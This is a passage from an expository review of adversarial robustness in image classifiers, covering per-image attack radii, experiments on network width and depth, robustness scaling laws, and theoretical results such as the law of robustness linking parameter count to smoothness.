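Clean accuracy rose by four to nine points, and robust accuracy changed by less than three. (Elsewhere the paper gives 90.7% instead of 91.3% for the wide CIFAR-10 network.) A smaller fixed radius would also raise clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255. IAAT had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of them. Some of the gain may come from training on clean copies of misclassified images, which a fixed-radius method could also do.

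The improvement in robustness on the wide network is doubtful. Its accuracy under direct attack rose by 1.7 points, but its accuracy under attacks prepared on a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%. AutoAttack did not yet exist, and long PGD runs can miss adversarial examples. Balaji and colleagues also tested mixup adversarial training, another method meant to raise clean accuracy, which blends pairs of training images. On the wide network, its accuracy fell from 45.0% under ten steps of PGD to 36.4% under 1,000. IAAT lost only two points between the same two attacks, which is reassuring but does not rule out a larger drop under AutoAttack.

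On ImageNet, IAAT behaved more like training at a smaller radius. Compared with a 152-layer network trained at a fixed 16/255, it raised clean accuracy from 57.3% to 67.4% and accuracy at 8/255 from 54.8% to 59.3%, but lowered accuracy at 16/255 from 40.4% to 27.9%. The attacks were targeted, so they had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is much harder than causing any error. Balaji and colleagues did not train ImageNet networks at smaller fixed radii, so a plain network trained at 8/255 or 12/255 might have done equally well.

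Three related methods also vary the attack's strength from image to image. Margin-maximizing training (MMA), by Ding and colleagues, searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify an image, rather than storing a radius, and trains at that point. This pushes the decision boundary away from the image. MMA's main purpose is robustness, whereas Balaji and colleagues mostly wanted to recover clean accuracy. Customized adversarial training (CAT) is closer to IAAT. It starts each image's radius at zero, raises it as long as the network still classifies the attacked image correctly, and makes the training label less certain as the radius grows. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) keeps one maximum radius for all images but stops the PGD attack soon after the network first makes a mistake, so images near the decision boundary move less than the radius allows.

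All four methods set the attack strength for each image based on the current network's mistakes. This takes little compute and tends to weaken attacks on images that really are ambiguous. But a network can also fail on a clear image because it relies on a weak feature, and IAAT would then shrink the radius and leave the weakness in place. Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training avoids this in principle because its standard is what a person would see, but a training program can only estimate that.

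## What experiments show about wider networks

Setting a separate radius for each image makes training easier by weakening some of the attacks. A developer can instead keep the attacks unchanged and enlarge the network. Larger networks are usually more robust, but the gains are modest. On CIFAR-10, doubling the width of a standard network quadruples its parameters and adds between 1 and 2.4 points of robust accuracy. Widening the wrong part of the network can reduce robustness.

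### The first capacity experiments

Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network for MNIST, with two channels in its first convolutional layer, four in its second, and 64 neurons in a fully connected layer. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers and trained each network on clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples with a radius of 0.3. Four doublings give 32 channels, 64 channels and 1,024 neurons, the size of the network that kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack.

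Small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify digits accurately from clean images. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a small network has to give up accuracy on clean images to gain any robustness.

Larger networks still needed adversarial training to resist PGD. When trained only on clean images, they resisted one-step attacks somewhat better than smaller ones, mainly at small radii, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports zero accuracy against PGD at every network size. Its claim that PGD training is useless for low-capacity models is too strong, because Liu and colleagues successfully trained narrow networks by gradually increasing the radius.

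For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide, which has roughly a hundred times as many weights. The wide network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. On both datasets, larger networks had lower loss on the adversarial examples used for training. Larger networks were also harder to fool with adversarial examples made for a different network.

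Fitting the training attacks better does not guarantee much more robustness on new images. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had almost enough capacity for its training set, since it resisted nearly all attacks on those images, but it resisted fewer than half of the attacks on test images. In Balaji and colleagues' fixed-radius baselines, replacing an 18-layer network with a WRN-32-10 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.7 points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.4.

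The idea that robustness needs capacity is slightly older than PGD training. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) varied the width of Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet, by multiplying the number of channels in every convolution by factors between 0.5 and 2. Clean accuracy rose with width, so they measured robustness as the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy. After adversarial training, this ratio also rose with width, and at double width it came close to 1 for one-step attacks. Without adversarial training, the ratio was highest at an intermediate width.

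This experiment's weakness is that the networks trained only on one-step attacks. At the normal width and a radius of 16/255, accuracy was 73.9% under the one-step attack used in training and 1.5% under an iterative version of it. The ratio for iterative attacks also tended to rise with width, with some exceptions, but it was not close to 1 for any network. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks and got no benefit. They suggested that a benefit might require much larger models.

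### Depth on ImageNet

Three years later, Xie and Yuille (2019) did get iterative training to work on ImageNet in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*. They trained residual networks on 30-step PGD examples with a radius of 16/255 and tested them against 2,000-step attacks. These attacks were targeted, like those Balaji and colleagues used on ImageNet, so the accuracies look high compared with those measured under untargeted attacks.

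Xie and Yuille enlarged their networks by adding layers and kept the width fixed. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points after adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points after ordinary training. Ordinary training gained little beyond 200 layers, while robust accuracy was still growing at 638. The adversarially trained 638-layer network also classified 68.7% of clean images correctly, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer one. They took this as a sign of underfitting, arguing that attacked images are more varied than clean ones, so a network deep enough for ordinary training may still be too shallow for adversarial training.

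Other training choices mattered at least as much as depth in the same experiments. With 152 layers, training on attacked images alone gave 39.2% robust accuracy, while adding the clean images to each batch gave 20.9%. The cause seems to be batch normalization, which rescales each channel using statistics from the whole batch. Clean and attacked images have different statistics, and keeping separate statistics for each raised the robust accuracy of mixed training to 38.3%. When training on attacked images alone, using 30 attack steps instead of 10 added 2.4 points, the same gain as the 186 extra layers.

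### A grid of widths and depths

Gowal and colleagues varied width and depth together on CIFAR-10. They used plain adversarial training at 8/255 and tested at the same radius with their combination of strong PGD attacks. Each cell below gives robust accuracy in per cent without extra data, then with 500,000 extra images.

| Depth | Widening factor 10 | Widening factor 15 | Widening factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
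| 28 | 50.80 / 58.41 | 51.79 / 59.81 | 51.78 / 59.90 |
| 34 | 51.18 / 58.52 | 51.12 / 59.61 | 52.91 / 60.90 |
| 40 | 51.89 / 59.47 | 52.18 / 60.44 | 53.19 / 60.97 |
| 46 | 52.02 / 59.40 | 52.74 / 60.56 | 53.24 / 61.14 |

The largest network, which has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, had robust accuracy 2.4 points higher without extra data and 2.7 points higher with it. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.85% to 87.22% without extra data and from 90.93% to 92.08% with it.

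These gains are well above the noise, but many of the smaller differences in the grid are not. Gowal and colleagues repeated runs only for the smallest network, and the results varied by about a quarter of a point. If the other networks vary as much, the difference between two cells has a standard deviation of about a third of a point, so a gap of less than 0.7 points is weak evidence of a real difference. Noise may explain some odd results. For example, at a depth of 34 without extra data, widening from 10 to 15 did nothing, but widening from 15 to 20 added 1.8 points.

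Averages over the four depths are more reliable. On average, doubling the width from 10 to 20 added 1.3 points without extra data and 1.8 points with it, and the gain was larger with extra data at every depth. This would be expected if robust accuracy is limited by too few images as well as too little capacity. Training with the extra images raised robust accuracy by 7.3 to 8.5 points at every size, though it also used larger batches and a different number of epochs. The smallest network with extra images was 5 points more robust than the largest without them.

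For a similar number of parameters, adding depth can improve robustness more than adding width. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 are almost the same size, because seven blocks per group times 15² is close to four blocks times 20², and both took about five hours to train. The deeper network was more robust by 0.96 points without extra data and by 0.66 points with it. WRN-46-10, with less than half the parameters of WRN-28-20, matched its robustness without extra data and was only half a point behind with it. Adding layers to a 28-layer network may therefore be a better choice than doubling its width.

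Doubling the width from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-28-20 gained about a point but more than tripled the training time, which was an hour and a half for the WRN-28-10 on the same hardware. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and tests with that average, added 1.4 points to the small network without extra data and 0.7 points with it, for almost no extra computation. Changing the activation function from ReLU to Swish, a smooth alternative, added 0.8 points without extra data and 1.1 points with it.

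Gowal and colleagues then combined these changes with TRADES and larger networks, and tested the results with AutoAttack:

| Setting | Best earlier network | New training, same size | New training, WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without extra data | 53.74% | 56.86% (WRN-34-20) | 57.20% |
| With extra data | 59.53% | 62.80% (WRN-28-10) | 65.88% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the training method when there was no extra data, but about half came from size when there was. Size also increased much more in the second row, sevenfold instead of 1.4-fold, so comparing the rows doesn't isolate the effect of data. The rows are still consistent with the grid, where larger networks gained more from their width when they had more images.

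### Where the width should go

Each network in that grid uses a single widening factor throughout. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, varied the factor separately in each of the three groups of blocks, which they call stages. They started from WRN-34-10 and used plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last stage has most of the weights because it has the most channels. The table shows the results of narrowing only that stage.

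| Widening factor of last stage | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (standard) | 46.2 million | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 8 | 33.8 million | 87.17% | 52.62% |
| 6 | 24.1 million | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 4 | 17.1 million | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 2 | 12.7 million | 86.79% | 53.95% |

Removing almost two thirds of the parameters raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points and left clean accuracy unchanged. Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, so the benefit does not come from smaller size alone.

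The number of blocks followed a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each of three stages. The standard network, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th. The best network had nine, seven and one, and reached 54.03% robust accuracy with less than half the standard network's parameters. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points, more than twice the spread across Gowal and colleagues' whole grid for either amount of data. Removing the last stage entirely, however, made the network 2 points less robust than the standard one.

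The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between runs for these networks, but some of them appear in two experiments. The standard network scored 51.43% in the experiment on depth and 52.04% in the one on width, and the network with a last-stage factor of 4 scored 54.28% in one table and 54.99% in another. Scores can therefore differ by 0.6 or 0.7 points without any change in the architecture. The gain from the narrower last stage is about three times as large as these differences.

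Huang and colleagues attributed the gain to a smaller Lipschitz constant. Narrowing the last stage lowered their PGD-based estimate of the constant and made predictions more stable. They also proved that an upper bound on the constant grows with width, and exponentially with depth, when the weights are random with a fixed variance. Trained weights are not random, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. The measurements are still hard to interpret, because narrowing the first stage made that stage's output less sensitive but not the whole network's. Huang and colleagues suspect that the last stage matters more because it is closest to the output.

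They then kept the proportions 10, 10 and 4 and scaled all three stages together:

| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.1 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.3 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

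The first doubling of width added 3.2 points of robust accuracy, the second 0.9 and the third 0.4. Clean accuracy levelled off more slowly. The network with 4.3 million parameters was more robust under this attack than the standard one with 46.2 million, so parameter count alone does not reliably predict robustness.

These figures all come from 20-step PGD, which can overstate the robustness of some networks more than others. Huang and colleagues also used AutoAttack to compare the widest network in the table with WRN-34-12, which has about the same number of parameters but the usual proportions. Each cell gives accuracy under 20-step PGD, then under AutoAttack, for the checkpoint that did best under PGD.

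| Training method | WRN-34-12 | Widening factors 20, 20, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 53.09% / 49.18% | 55.35% / 50.03% |
| TRADES | 56.01% / 51.83% | 57.66% / 53.46% |
| MART | 57.95% / 51.21% | 59.13% / 52.48% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 65.56% / 60.96% | 66.51% / 61.56% |

Under plain adversarial training, the advantage shrank from 2.3 points to 0.9 with the stronger attacks. Under TRADES, it stayed at 1.6 points. The new proportions seem to help at a fixed size, though by less than they appear to under PGD. The 17-million-parameter network may not keep its full lead over the standard one under AutoAttack, since the advantage shrank most under plain adversarial training.

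The same change gave small gains on other architectures. Narrowing the last layers of a VGG network cut its parameters from 9.2 million to 5.8 million and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.84% to 40.65%. The gain was only 0.2 points for DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones.

### Adding channels during training

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, let the training process decide where the width goes. Their method works on an 18-layer residual network with eight blocks:

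1. Start with a quarter of the usual number of channels inside each block. The number of channels that a block passes on to the next one stays fixed.
2. Train adversarially. At regular intervals, attack a batch of images and record the output of every block.
3. For each block, estimate how many independent directions its outputs use, and divide this by the number of channels inside the block.
4. Add about 15% more channels to the block with the highest ratio. Ten such additions bring a block up to its usual width.

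The estimate in step 3 is the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values. The effective rank is 8 if the outputs vary equally in eight directions, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. A high ratio means a few channels must produce a varied output. The connections from the new channels to the block's output start at zero, so adding them does not change the network's predictions until training resumes.

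GRAPE also includes a stabilization method, which smooths the loss around the current weights and emphasizes images that are easy to attack. The table separates the two parts. All the networks need about the same amount of computation per prediction.

| Method | Parameters, relative to standard | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
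| Guided growth only | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilization only | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilization and growth in a fixed order | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE (stabilization and guided growth) | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

The full method gained 5.2 points, but stabilization alone gained 4.4. Growth in a fixed order ends with the standard architecture, so its extra 0.5 points are the cleanest test of whether it matters when channels are added. Ye and colleagues concluded that it does, but a difference that small could easily be noise, and they tested only on CIFAR-10 and did not use AutoAttack. The 1.6 points from guided growth without stabilization are more convincing, but that network also ended up with a different shape.

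A weight in an early block takes more computation than one in a late block, because the network applies it at more positions in the image. The GRAPE network has 21% fewer parameters than the standard one for the same computation, so its early blocks are probably relatively wider and its late blocks relatively narrower. Huang and colleagues arrived at the same arrangement by hand.

### Scaling laws for robust classifiers

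A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts accuracy from quantities such as the number of parameters and the number of training images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fitted such laws to wide residual networks trained adversarially on large sets of generated CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy rose with both network size and the amount of data, but was predicted to level off near 90%.

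The plateau is an extrapolation. The best network from Wang and colleagues reached only about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the best from Huang, Chen and Lin only about 72%. A formula that fits networks in this range could be wrong by several points for much larger ones.

There is also reason to expect a limit below 100% whatever the network, because some attacked images no longer fit their original labels, as with some perturbations of 16/255. People also misread some of the attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues showed them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites such invalid images as part of the reason for the plateau.

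The laws also include the quality of the generated images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real images. Better images allow a network to reach the same robustness with less computation, and poor images limit the gain from a larger network or dataset. Gowal and colleagues had seen something similar with photographs from the internet, which they ranked by how confidently a CIFAR-10 classifier recognised them. Using the top 200,000, 500,000 and 1 million photographs gave robust accuracies of 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89% respectively. The last 500,000 brought no gain, probably because fewer of them belonged to the ten classes.

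Zimmerli and colleagues cite work by Singh, Croce and Hein in which larger ImageNet models generally had higher accuracy under AutoAttack. Such models also differ in architecture and training method, so this is stronger evidence for the value of size in general than for width.

### Ready-made models under other perturbations

Model size can appear to matter far more in studies of ready-made models, because these studies measure a different kind of robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 image models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They did not train these models on PGD examples. They tested them on colour changes, geometric patterns laid over the image, added objects, ordinary corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of the same objects. Many of these perturbations are easy to see, and none relies on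 the model's gradients.

Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a perturbation causes the model to misclassify. It fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images. Because larger models tend to be trained on more data, they also fitted both quantities at once. The effect of size fell only slightly, to 12.5 points, while the effect of data fell to 0.5 points.

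This comparison has little in common with the one on CIFAR-10, where extra images helped much more than extra parameters, so the apparent contradiction may come from how the two were done. Gowal and colleagues changed one thing at a time under a fixed training method, whereas the 36 models also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality. DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest attack success rate, 10.3% for its largest member. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web came close but did not beat it.

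The perturbations are also a much weaker test than PGD because nobody searched for the worst case. A large model may handle a pattern drawn over a picture of a fox and still fail when an attacker uses its gradients. Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar gap between one-step and iterative attacks, even in adversarially trained networks. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as a next step, to see whether their trends still hold.

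## Why robust fitting needs more parameters: the mathematical results

Larger networks tend to be more robust, but experiments alone cannot determine whether robustness requires the extra size or whether size merely makes training easier. Several theorems show that, under various assumptions, a network with too few parameters cannot both fit its training data and keep its output steady around each example. Most of these theorems concern the total number of parameters and do not specify whether those parameters should go into width or depth.

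### Boundaries that must go around boxes

Mądry and colleagues used a picture to explain why robust classifiers need more capacity. An ℓ∞ attack can move each data point anywhere within a box around it. A straight line that separates two classes of points may still cut through some of these boxes, and classifying every box correctly then requires a more complicated boundary.

Three points are enough to show why robust fitting can need more parameters. Suppose (0, 0.2) and (2, 0.2) are positive and (1, 0) is negative. The horizontal line at height 0.1 separates them. If each coordinate can change by up to ε, each point becomes a box that the classifier must label correctly throughout. The positive boxes reach down to 0.2 − ε and the negative box reaches up to ε, so the line works only while ε is below 0.1. No other line does better, because a line with both positive boxes on one side also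 has everything between them on that side, and the negative box overlaps that region once ε exceeds 0.1. A boundary with a single bend, at height 0.85 − 1.5|x − 1|, still classifies all three boxes correctly at ε = 0.3. From ε = 0.5 onwards, boxes of opposite classes meet, and no classifier can be right everywhere.

### The VC dimension of a robust fit

To state this idea as a theorem, we need a measure of how complicated a network's boundaries can be. The VC dimension of a set of classifiers is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension three, because they can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row, but cannot produce all sixteen labellings for any set of four points. A network architecture defines a set of classifiers, one for each choice of weights.

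Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, used this measure to compare ordinary and robust fitting of n points in d dimensions, all more than 2r apart in Euclidean distance. For an ordinary fit, the architecture must be able to match any labels on any such points. This requires a VC dimension of at least n, and a four-layer network with a VC dimension at most of order n log n is enough. For a robust fit, the network must also give each point's label to the whole ball of radius r around it. Gao and colleagues proved that this requires a VC dimension of order nd.

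Their proof turns a robust fit of n balls into an ordinary labelling of nd/2 points:

1. Place n/2 cluster centres at least 6r apart. Around each centre, put d points, one along each coordinate axis, at a tiny distance from the centre.
2. Give all nd/2 points arbitrary labels. In each cluster, some hyperplane through the centre has the positive points on one side and the negative points on the other.
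3. On each side of that hyperplane, put a ball of radius r that contains the points on that side. This is possible because the ball is so large compared with the cluster that its surface is almost flat there.
4. The n balls do not overlap, so a network that can fit any n points robustly can give each ball the right label. It then labels all nd/2 points correctly.

For a fixed number of layers, the VC dimension of a ReLU network is proportional to its number of parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor. A robust fit at fixed depth therefore needs almost nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 input values per image, nd is 154 million, more than four times as many parameters as a WRN-28-10 has.

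The theorem does not imply that CIFAR-10 needs so many parameters, because it covers architectures that could fit any labels on any well-separated points, including the artificial clusters in the proof. Real photographs and their labels are far more regular. The bound also weakens if depth is unlimited, because the VC dimension can then grow with the square of the number of parameters. The minimum is then only √(nd), or about 12,000 parameters for CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues concluded that greater width is in some sense necessary, but depth also raises the VC dimension, so their theorem supports larger networks, not specifically wider ones.

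### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reached the same product nd by a different route. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change anywhere. Their theorem concerns networks that fit noisy labels below the noise level, meaning that the average squared error on the training data is smaller than the variance of the noise. Such a network must have memorized some of the noise. With high probability, every function with p parameters that does this to n training points in d dimensions has

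Lipschitz constant ≥ c · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors, where c depends on the noise and on how far below its level the fit goes. With about n parameters, the Lipschitz constant must grow like √d. It can stay bounded only if p is of order nd, which is d times as many parameters as an ordinary fit needs.

Besides noisy labels, the law assumes that the function varies smoothly with its parameters and that the size of each parameter grows at most polynomially with n and d. Finally, it assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every function with Lipschitz constant L stays within a few multiples of L/√d of its mean for almost all inputs. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions, which are a little more realistic for images in several classes.

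The proof starts with a single function chosen before seeing the data. For example, let f(x) = 5x₁ on the unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions, where x₁ is the first coordinate. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 5. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.032, so f has a standard deviation of about 0.16. An output of 1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from the mean, and fewer than one input in a billion produces an output that large. By isoperimetry, a similar limit applies to every function in d dimensions with a small Lipschitz constant L. The function may output +1 often or −1 often, but at least one of these outputs has probability no more than about exp(−d/L²).

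If the labels are random, about half of the n training points carry the label that f rarely outputs. The probability that f fits them all is then about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of N such functions fits is at most N times as large, so a fit is very unlikely unless log N is at least nd/L². If each of p parameters can take k values, there are k^p functions and log N is p log k, so p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law. Real parameters are continuous, but rounding them to a fine grid barely changes the function unless they are enormous.

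The bound is close to the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so a function can have a smooth bump at each training point whose height is the label and which falls to zero before the next training point. The function's slope stays below a constant, and it needs only n(d + 1) parameters to store the points and labels. To use fewer parameters, Bubeck and Sellke first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions. This shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(nd/p) and makes the bumps steeper by the same factor, which matches the bound.

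The law also limits what compression can achieve. If most weights are zero, the bound depends on the number of nonzero weights instead of p, up to a logarithmic factor. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor in the size of the large network. Stopping training before the network fits the noise is more promising, since the law then does not apply. Many researchers already stop early to avoid robust overfitting.

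### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with the sizes of real networks, in a discussion they called "highly speculative". They replaced d with a smaller effective dimension because images occupy only a small part of pixel space.

| | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, n | 6 × 10⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| Values per image | 784 | about 2 × 10⁵ |
| Effective dimension | 15 to 150 | a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values |
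| Predicted minimum, nd | 10⁶ to 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| Size of robustly trained networks | 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶ | 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

The MNIST sizes come from the capacity experiment of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. Bubeck and Sellke considered their prediction far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per training example, but it fits better only if a network counts as robust at the size where accuracy levels off, rather than where it jumps. The classical rule gives 6 × 10⁴ parameters, about a third of the size at the jump, while the low end of their prediction, 10⁶, is five times the size at the jump.

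For ImageNet, they suggested that robust models might not exist yet because current networks are about a hundred times too small. This conclusion depends heavily on the effective dimension. They cite one estimate of about 40, which would lower the prediction to 6 × 10⁸ parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. They give a reason to prefer a higher value: for isoperimetry, data confined to a small region behave as though they had more dimensions, but nobody has measured the quantity the theorem depends on.

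The comparison is loose in other ways too. The theorem is about training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured robust accuracy on new images. The theorem uses ℓ2 distance, but the MNIST attacks used ℓ∞. MNIST labels contain little random noise, so Bubeck and Sellke treated the couple of percent of images that good models misclassify as the noise level. The formula omits constants and logarithmic factors, which could easily shift the prediction by a factor of ten.

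### How the minimum size grows with the radius

The perturbation radius does not appear in the law, but a short calculation brings it in. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1 and a network fits them exactly. If its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/ε, its output cannot reach zero until the input has moved by ε, so the predicted class is safe within that radius. The law allows such a small constant only if √(nd/p) is at most about 1/ε, which means

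p ≥ ndε²

up to constants and logarithms. Doubling the radius quadruples the minimum number of parameters. The table applies the formula to 50,000 random points of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions, with ε as an ℓ2 radius on that scale.

| Radius ε | Minimum number of parameters, ndε² |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 61,000 |
| 0.05 | 384,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 | 6.1 million |
| 0.4 | 24.6 million |

Below a radius of 1/√d, here 0.018, the formula gives fewer than n parameters, so robustness adds nothing to the classical requirement. Random points of length 1 are about 1.4 apart, so at a radius of about 0.7 the balls around points with opposite labels start to overlap, and no number of parameters is enough for a robust fit.

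This is a heuristic reading of a lower bound. The bound allows a network with four times the parameters to be robust at twice the radius, but it does not guarantee that training will make it robust. A Lipschitz constant of 1/ε is also not strictly necessary for robustness at every training point. The constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere, and a robust classifier can still switch abruptly halfway between two classes, where no attack within the radius reaches. Experiments have not settled the matter either, because Gowal et al. and Huang et al. varied network size only at a fixed radius of 8/255.

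Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, proved a related result without the heuristic step. They define ρ as the radius divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels, so the balls touch at ρ = 1. For any number of points N and dimension d, they construct a dataset that a ReLU network can fit robustly only if its first hidden layer has at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) neurons, a lower bound on width that grows with the square of the radius.

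An example with d + 1 points shows why. The origin has one label, and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes have the other. If the first layer has m neurons and m is less than d, the input can move within a subspace of at least d − m dimensions without changing any neuron's output. At least one axis point lies within √(m/d) of this subspace. An attacker can move each point by up to ρ/2, so if √(m/d) is less than ρ, the attacker can move that axis point and the origin until the difference between them lies in the subspace. The network then gives both the same output, although their labels differ. To prevent this, m must be at least ρ²d.

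On CIFAR-10, half the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes is about 27/255, so a radius of 8/255 corresponds to a ratio of 0.30. A worst-case dataset with that ratio and dimension would need about 270 neurons in the first layer. At 16/255 the ratio exceeds one half, and a stronger ℓ∞ result from Kim and colleagues for that range requires 3,072 neurons, one per input dimension. Neither figure is a practical obstacle for image networks, because a convolutional layer with only 16 channels already has 16,384 neurons when applied to a 32-by-32 image.

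Their bounds on the total number of parameters are looser. For very small ratios ρ, up to 1/(5N√d), a robust fit takes about √N parameters, the same as an ordinary fit by a deep ReLU network. For ratios above 1/(5√d), their construction uses about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters, while the part of their lower bound that comes from the first layer grows only as ρ². Doubling the radius therefore multiplies the construction's parameter count by sixteen, but that part of the lower bound by only four. The true growth rate is unknown.

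### What the law implies about width and depth

A network with one hidden layer of m neurons has about md parameters, so √(nd/p) is about √(n/m), and the law implies that a smooth fit takes about one neuron per training point. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured this before the general law was proved, with no restriction on the size of the weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture up to a logarithm for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, and shows that 2n neurons are enough when the points are well separated in high dimensions.

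The original proof does not work for arbitrary weights because no finite grid covers them. Shmalo solves this by looking at where the function bends. Each ReLU neuron bends it along one hyperplane, and neurons with different hyperplanes cannot cancel each other's bends. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change slope by at most 2L at a bend, so any such function can be described equivalently with moderate weights, however large the original weights were. The resulting bound depends on the number of distinct hyperplanes, so a wide layer of duplicate neurons is no better than a narrow layer.

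In deeper networks the restriction on weights is necessary. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network that violates the law, using one adjustable parameter and a very unusual activation function. The number of parameters also no longer determines the width, since many combinations of width and depth give the same number. For a network with D layers, their basic bound is √(nd/(Dp)), which falls as depth increases. Taken literally, this favours putting parameters into depth, and Gowal and colleagues found that deeper networks did somewhat better than wider ones of the same size. But the factor D almost disappears from the bound if the layers' weight matrices are not too large, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Bubeck and Sellke left the role of depth as an open question.

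### Other data and other losses

The factor d in the law comes from assuming that the input distribution satisfies isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped this assumption and allowed any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant then falls to √(n/p), so about n parameters might be enough for a smooth fit. They noted that networks with 10⁶ parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly and networks with 10⁷ to 10⁸ can fit ImageNet robustly. These counts are much closer to n than to nd. The ImageNet figure is doubtful, since Xie and Yuille found signs that even networks much deeper than usual underfit under attack.

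Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied distributions between these extremes, whose concentration is weaker than isoperimetry, with exponential instead of Gaussian tails. The original bound still holds as long as the parameter count, with its logarithmic factors, is at most about 61n. Beyond that, the guarantee weakens towards n√d/p, and for some distributions the original bound does fail. A smooth fit might then take only about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, that would be 55 parameters per training example instead of 3,072. The proofs don't establish which of these cases best describes photographs, so that has to be tested empirically.

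Wu and colleagues also proved a bound that applies regardless of network capacity. In a bounded region of d dimensions, n points must lie within about n^(−1/d) of their neighbors, so a function that fits their noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d). For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is effectively no constraint. With an effective dimension of 15, it is about 2, and 50 million points would raise it to 3.3. Wu and colleagues suggested that reducing a very large training set could improve robustness. Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests otherwise, since robust accuracy was still rising when Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million generated images.

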